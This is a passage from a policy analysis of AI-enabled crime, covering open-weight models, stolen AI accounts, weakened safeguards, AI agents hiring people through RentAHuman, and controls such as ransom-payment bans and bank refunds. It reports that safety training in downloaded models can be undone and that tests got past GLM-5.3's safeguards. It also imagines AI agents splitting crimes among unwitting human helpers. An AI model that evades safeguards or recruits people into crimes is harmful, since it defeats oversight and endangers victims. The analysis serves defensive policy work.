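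An offender could rent the chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 18 chips would cost $270 for a five-hour attack, but about $39,000 for a month of continuous use. Renting therefore suits occasional attacks better than thousands of scam conversations running day and night. A scammer can use a much weaker model, which is cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

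Offenders who use a company that hosts open-weight models don't need the hardware to run them. This can also be cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, short tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2, though other hosts may charge different prices. But a host can see what its customers do, so offenders again face the kind of exposure they were trying to avoid.

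Downloadable models can also be less reliable. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack and then stalled. A lone operator who does not understand the work may be unable to get it going again. Someone also has to install the model, give it tools and repair whatever breaks. Ament and colleagues spent about $1,000 on computing for each Firefox version they attacked, after spending more than $100,000 on preparation and testing. A less careful criminal could spend less, but would still need far more than $1,000.

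Running a model privately gives offenders one lasting advantage, because nobody else can change or withdraw it. Forum members used to complain that tricks for getting round a company's safeguards stopped working within a week. An offender with a working setup at home can keep using it for years.

### How many offenders do this?

Nobody has counted the offenders who use downloadable models or stolen accounts. In December 2025, SentinelLABS reported clear and growing interest in open models among criminals and predicted that the top ransomware crews would eventually run their own models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could misuse GLM-5.2. These discussions are evidence of interest but don't show that anyone has used the model successfully in a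 crime.

Three of the six best-documented cases of lone or nearly lone offenders involved commercial AI services, which suggests that many offenders still find these more convenient than downloadable models. But when someone runs a model privately, those companies have no activity to detect, and investigators examining a victim's network often cannot tell which model the attacker used. Hughes and colleagues' forum data end in July 2026, about a month after GLM-5.2 appeared, so they cannot show much about how criminals used the stronger models.

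Evidence of harm is also disputed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, wrote that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He thought that releasing Claude Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. Weeks later, a wave of serious flaws in widely used software came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous. He reasonably points out that a flaw is only one of several things an attack needs. A rise in reported flaws doesn't prove harm either, because defenders are also looking for them. But a month or two is a short time to judge, since ransomware victims often keep quiet and offenders need time to learn new tools.

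### Stolen and resold accounts

An offender who wants the strongest models has to use a company's service. If the company has banned him, or he doesn't want to give his name, he can use someone else's login or key, which is a string of characters that lets a program use the service on the owner's account. The victim's good reputation then protects the offender, and the victim may also pay the bill. A member of ShinyHunters used one stolen Claude login to attack companies for about three weeks.

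Stealing access to AI models takes enough work that some people specialize in doing it for others. An offender who buys access from them depends on a specialist again, even though AI has replaced several others. The buyer has to find a seller, pay him and trust that the account works. Hughes and colleagues found fraudsters exploiting that trust by selling fake access to Claude.

If, as before, each contact has a 5 percent chance of exposing an offender during a crime, an offender with two contacts left runs a 9.75 percent risk of exposure. Adding an account seller raises the risk to 14.3 percent, still well below the 22.6 percent he faced with five partners. But if the seller passes customers' requests through his own accounts, he can read and store everything they ask the AI to do. Police who seized his records could then learn about all his customers' crimes at once.

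In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people who, it said, had used customers' stolen keys to enter its AI services and had resold the access to people making harmful images. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 the company named four of the defendants and said that members had started blaming one another, some of them in emails to its lawyers. Partners in older kinds of crime also turn on each other. The case concerned images, not ransomware or fraud, and one lawsuit cannot show whether the trade in stolen access shrank or its customers found another seller.

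AI companies can make the trade in stolen accounts less profitable by detecting sudden changes in an account's behaviour and quickly cancelling exposed keys. As with Google's accounts, a rising black-market price would suggest that the defences were working, provided demand had not grown.

### Tests before release

A government or developer can test a model before its weights are published, while the decision to publish can still be changed. Britain and the United States did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

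Such a test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, it held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. In the example above, defenders needed 90 days to find a flaw, fix it and install the repair, so a two-week delay helps mostly with flaws they already know about.

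### Safeguards built into the weights

Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. Only the training comes with a downloaded model, and users can often undo it. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude. But SaferAI, a nonprofit, found something similar when it tested the earlier GLM-5.2, which refused none of the harmful hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

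Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by reducing the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Restoring a missing ability should be harder than removing a refusal. Yet K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Moonshot aimed the reduction at writing attacks on software flaws, but taking over a network also depends on planning and persistence, which ordinary users want too. Developers may therefore find it easier to remove narrow skills than the general competence that makes an agent useful to a lone operator.

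### Hosts and computing providers

Companies that host open-weight models can check customers, set terms of use and watch for crime much as closed AI companies do. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Because some hosts are this large, a rule that covered the biggest ones would apply to a great deal of use.

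*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Companies that host the model would therefore have to set their own rules, and there is little sign that they enforce strict ones. No provider blocked Ament and colleagues' research attacks on Firefox. To tell such researchers from criminals, hosts would have to verify security customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their strongest hacking models. Offenders would also move to whichever host checked least. Spammers would have switched banks in the same way if more than a few had been willing to take them.

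Firms that rent out chips know less, because they see the customer, the payment and the hours of use, but not normally what the model is doing. They could still verify the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a very large model, which would give police a name to ask for after an attack, just as the cryptocurrency exchange gave the FBI Volkov's. The check would burden few people, since hardly anyone needs 18 specialised chips for private use. But it would miss offenders who rent through a stolen company account, and it could never catch scammers who run models on home computers. The threshold would also have to keep falling as smaller models became more capable.

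## Which roles still need other people, and what controls work there?

Offenders who use AI still need people to receive money under a real identity, handle drugs and cash, appear in person, and vouch for strangers. AI can help with parts of these jobs, but AI agents can also hire people to do them, which creates new handoffs. Among the controls that apply here, a British rule that makes banks refund deceived customers has the best evidence. Fraud fell after the rule began, although some of it probably moved to payments the rule does not cover.

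### What people still have to do

An offender who wants to spend his money usually needs an account in somebody's name at a bank or exchange. A program can split a payment among hundreds of cryptocurrency wallets in minutes, but that only delays the need for an account. AI can produce a convincing picture of a passport, which may fool a company that checks only an uploaded image. It can't add a record to a government database or forge the digital signature on a passport's chip, so a company that checks these can still reject the forgery. Banks also look for accounts that receive money from strangers and send it straight on, and this pattern is the same whether the name on the account is real or invented.

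Some people still prefer to buy accounts that others have opened. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job posts on RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people. One post offered $150 for each verified account with a financial company, and 35 people applied.

AI changes the handling of drugs and cash least. It could plan a courier's route and answer customers' messages, which might replace a manager but not the courier. A seller who uses the post replaces the courier with a legitimate carrier, but people still have to pack and receive the parcel. A producer still has to get past the controls on precursor chemicals.

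AI can generate a face and a voice for a video call, so it may replace people who only have to appear on screen. It can't collect a parcel or take the keys to a building. Some people may still pay for a real person on screen. Another RentAHuman post offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to take someone else's place in job interviews and daily team meetings.

Vouching for strangers has probably become more valuable, because AI has made photographs and forum reputations easier to fake. An AI system could estimate a seller's honesty from his past messages, but it could not compensate a cheated customer unless somebody had put up the money. The few guarantee marketplaces that hold merchants' deposits therefore remain chokepoints.

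### An AI agent that hires people

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares an AI agent to the planner in a heist film, who recruits specialists and tells each only part of the plan. An agent could use an ordinary hiring platform to get one person to rent a van and another to drive it, without telling either why. Krook concludes that AI does not need robots to commit physical crimes.

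AI agents can already hire people through RentAHuman, which Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent searches for people by skill, location and price, posts a task, and pays once the person has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports the platform's claim that more than 776,000 people have signed up. In one post that Krook quotes, an agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The errand was harmless, but it shows that software can arrange for a stranger to bring an object to a particular person at a set time.

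English law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an "innocent agent". ("Agent" here means a person who acts for somebody else, not an AI system.) In an old case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife. Likewise, a person who rents a van for an AI agent commits no crime if he knows nothing about the robbery. But somebody who knows the "essential matters" of the crime can be guilty as an accomplice, and Krook notes that deliberately asking no questions may count as knowing.

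Krook worries that crimes in which an AI agent hires a person could leave nobody responsible. He considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person would be liable in five scenarios: an agent that breaks the law without instructions, a user who orders a crime, a user whom nobody can identify, a group of users, and a team of agents. Of his 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no.

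That tally makes the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine noes are for the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario under current law. The clear yes is for criminals who deliberately use an AI agent, as most of the lone operators who matter in ransomware and fraud do. The law can already convict them, but they are hard to find. A hired helper may be useful to the police because, as Krook points out, he could be the only identifiable person in the case.

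### Krook's reforms

Krook would make users and hired people strictly liable (liable without proof of intent) for commonly known risks. For example, someone asked by an AI agent to accept a huge money transfer would have to make checks before agreeing. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, though he accepts that this could burden researchers who do it for good reasons. AI companies would be strictly liable for society-wide harm, and courts could infer a company's intent from its systems and policies. Krook rejects punishing AI agents themselves because a user could start another one.

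Strict liability for hired people could make crimes harder to solve. Prosecutors have to offer conspirators leniency to get them to talk, but an innocent helper has nothing to fear and no reason to protect a stranger. If he could go to prison for failing to make checks, he would have a reason to keep quiet. Krook also discusses tying each agent's actions to an identified human, which would be more useful to the police. If RentAHuman verified who was behind every agent that posted a job, the police could trace a worker's report of a suspicious job to a person.

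### Would the helpers notice?

One objection to Krook is that hired people notice odd requests, refuse them and report them. Human criminals could already hire strangers under false pretences, yet they often pay specialists who know the work is criminal. But deception does work for jobs that resemble ordinary office work. Many money mules thought they were handling payments for a foreign firm, and some of Conti's recruits did not know what the company did.

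Dividing a plan into smaller tasks makes each task look more innocent, but it also adds people who might notice something. As an invented example, suppose an agent hires five people and each has a 5 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job. The chance of at least one report is 22.6 percent. If the agent divides the same plan among 20 people and each person's chance of reporting falls to 1 percent, the overall chance falls only to 18.2 percent. If each person's chance stays at 5 percent, the overall chance rises to 64 percent. Dividing the work therefore protects the offender only if each person's chance of reporting falls faster than the number of helpers rises.

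The posts on RentAHuman suggest that many people would consider dubious work. An advertiser seeking people to create American email and phone accounts in bulk attracted 87 applications, and one seeking help with one-time login codes attracted 79. Applicants might not do the work, however, and advertisers had filled fewer than 3 percent of the 12,049 places on offer. Some advertisers may never have meant to pay. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page to complete an advertised task and sent proof, but the advertiser neither accepted the application nor paid.

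Neither Krook nor Mehta and Deshkumar describe a completed crime in which an AI agent recruited unwitting helpers. About a third of the posts came through channels designed for software, but people can use those channels too, and Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the clearest fraud to human operators. So far, the site is better evidence that offenders can recruit helpers cheaply than that AI agents are running crimes through them. Whether a person or an AI agent does the recruiting, each helper adds a handoff, and each payment passes through a company that keeps records.

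### Controls on the remaining handoffs

Several controls still work when an offender has no criminal partners, because they act on victims, banks, platforms or software.

| Control | Trade it affects | Cost to legitimate users | Where offenders could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ransom payments | Ransomware | Victims may lose data or services that they could have bought back | Victims who may still pay |
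| Duty to report ransomware | Ransomware | Paperwork during an emergency | Firms too small to have to report |
| Freezing of cryptocurrency | All three, mainly fraud | Innocent people may lose access to their money | Currencies that no company controls |
| Refunds by banks | Fraud | Delayed or blocked payments | International transfers and cryptocurrency |
| Checks by hiring platforms | Fraud, possibly drug deliveries | Some honest jobs removed | Reworded posts, private chat groups |
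| Faster software repairs | Ransomware | Interruptions and faulty updates | Weak passwords, tricked employees, old devices |

### Banning and reporting ransom payments

A ransomware attacker makes money only if the victim pays, however much of the attack AI carries out. In January 2025 the Home Office consulted on three measures for Britain: a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, a system for preventing some other payments, and a duty to report attacks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), the government said on 3 December 2026 that it would go ahead with the ban, which covers hospitals, schools and councils. It also said it would make medium and large businesses report attacks. Neither measure is law yet, but both are due to go into a National Security Bill.

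The UK's ransomware plan is weaker than the original proposals, which would have required victims outside the payment ban to tell officials before paying, so the government could block payments that broke sanctions. Now these victims will have to report an attack within 72 hours and again after 28 days, but will disclose a payment only after making it (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies that the ban covers. Attackers who can't tell which victims are banned from paying have little reason to avoid them.

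There is little evidence on whether bans on ransom payments work. StateScoop described bans on payments by public bodies in North Carolina and Florida in 2022, and the worry that attackers would turn to victims who were still allowed to pay. Jen Ellis, a co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, thought single-state bans were unlikely to have much effect, according to Government Technology's *Banning ransomware payments brings new challenges*. The article adds that a national ban covering private companies would reach further. The British ban is national but leaves out most private companies.

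AI could also make a ban on ransom payments less effective by lowering the cost of extra attacks. In the model of a ten-person ransomware group, 200 attempts a year produced about 13 successful attacks and four ransoms, because 30 percent of victims paid. If a ban cut that share to 10 percent, the group would collect about one ransom a year, but it could get back to four by making 600 attempts. Ten people would find that hard, but agents that cost $50 a run would make it much easier. About 38 organisations a year would then suffer a successful attack, instead of 13.

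A ban on ransom payments harms victims who cannot restore their systems. The Home Office accepted that its proposals could disproportionately affect the smallest firms, because they cannot afford specialist insurance or help with recovery, according to TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*. The 2026 plan exempts these firms from both the ban and the duty to report.

Since 30 May 2025, Australia has required companies with a turnover of at least A$3 million and operators of critical infrastructure to report any ransom they pay or someone else pays on their behalf, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware payment reporting FAQ*. They reported 94 payments in the first eight months, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). Between seven and 13 of the larger businesses outside critical infrastructure paid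 each month. The fine for failing to report is up to A$19,800, which is small compared with many ransoms. The figures show that payment is routine, but not whether reporting reduces it, because nobody kept a comparable count before the requirement began.

The British reporting duty would cover attacks as well as payments, so it could give researchers the count of attacks they need to judge police operations. If victims had to report the address they paid, the duty could also make up for the evidence investigators lose when a lone operator keeps the whole ransom. But lone operators may well choose small firms with weak security, and those firms would not have to report.

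### Freezing stablecoins and exchange accounts

The company that issues a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency with a steady price, such as USDT) can freeze the coins in a wallet. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in this way, and ransomware attackers often demand it, so only an exchange that receives those payments can freeze them.

Timing limits what freezing can achieve. When prosecutors froze $52 million across Xinbi's network, the marketplace had already processed over $24 billion. Victims may also take 18 months on average to report investment scams, according to evidence in Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Launderers need far less time than that, so freezing a victim's money after a complaint will often fail.

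Guarantee marketplaces are better targets because their merchants must leave deposits in place to reassure customers. Freezing those deposits would damage the vouching service, which AI has not replaced. The marketplaces could switch to a currency that no company controls, but the value of the deposits would then rise and fall with its price. The main risk to honest users is losing access to coins they didn't know were stolen, so issuers need a quick way to hear appeals.

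### Making banks refund deceived customers

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the payment and the firm that received it each cover half. The receiving firm's share is new and important because it makes a bank pay when a money mule uses one of its accounts.

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that the payments regulator hired to evaluate the rule, found that the value of these scams was about 21 percent (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and paperwork.

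The rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so Frontier Economics looked at which firms improved most. The five whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23 percent at most, and some did not improve. That is what we would expect if the rule worked, since the worst firms had the most to lose. But firms with unusually high fraud in one year also tend to have less in the next, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement. One firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

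Some fraud seems to have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though the cryptocurrency increase began before the rule did. If the rule caused the whole rise in international losses, and if scams not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the rule's yearly result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics expects the true result to be better, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

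There is little sign so far that refunds make customers careless, perhaps because only 24 percent of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025. In the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost in the scams it covers, and rejected 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the payments regulator (PSR, 2026). Honest customers sometimes face more warnings and delays, but Frontier Economics found limited evidence of serious harm.

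The rule does not cover the companies through which scammers reach their victims, although AI helps scammers most at that stage. The PSR says technology and telecoms companies must also act, and it plans to publish figures on which platforms fraudsters use.

### Checks by hiring platforms

Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for screening job posts on RentAHuman. The rules looked for signs such as requests to create accounts, offers of many places at low pay, and instructions to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts, and the researchers judged only one of those to be harmless.

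The rules would probably do worse in practice, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after classifying the posts and then tested them on the same posts. They also acknowledge that a careful advertiser could reword a request or split it across several posts. Other hiring sites have had similar problems for years, and earlier research they cite found that about 30 percent of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk. Despite their weaknesses, the rules cost almost nothing to run, and a platform that used them to remove the crudest posts would protect workers as well as fraud victims.

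Platforms could also tell workers whether a person or software is hiring them. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 posts as coming from a human, including all those that arrived through its channels for software. An accurate label might make workers more cautious about unusual requests. Offenders could respond by recruiting in private chat groups, but they would then have to find workers themselves and persuade them that they would be paid.

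### Repairing software faster

Installing an update protects a company whether its attacker is a gang or one person with AI. But an attacker can move on to easier targets, as the firewall offender did.

In the ransomware model, attackers get into a network 60 percent of the time. If faster updates cut that to 40 percent, their overall chance of success would fall by a third, and they would need 50 percent more attempts to succeed as often. Cheap agents make those extra attempts easier, as they do under a ban on payments. Updates help most when nearly everyone installs them, because attackers then run out of easy targets.

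Small firms often have nobody to install updates, and a rushed update can break a working system. The British government plans to spend £90 million helping small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks. Offenders could also exploit weak passwords, which updates don't fix.
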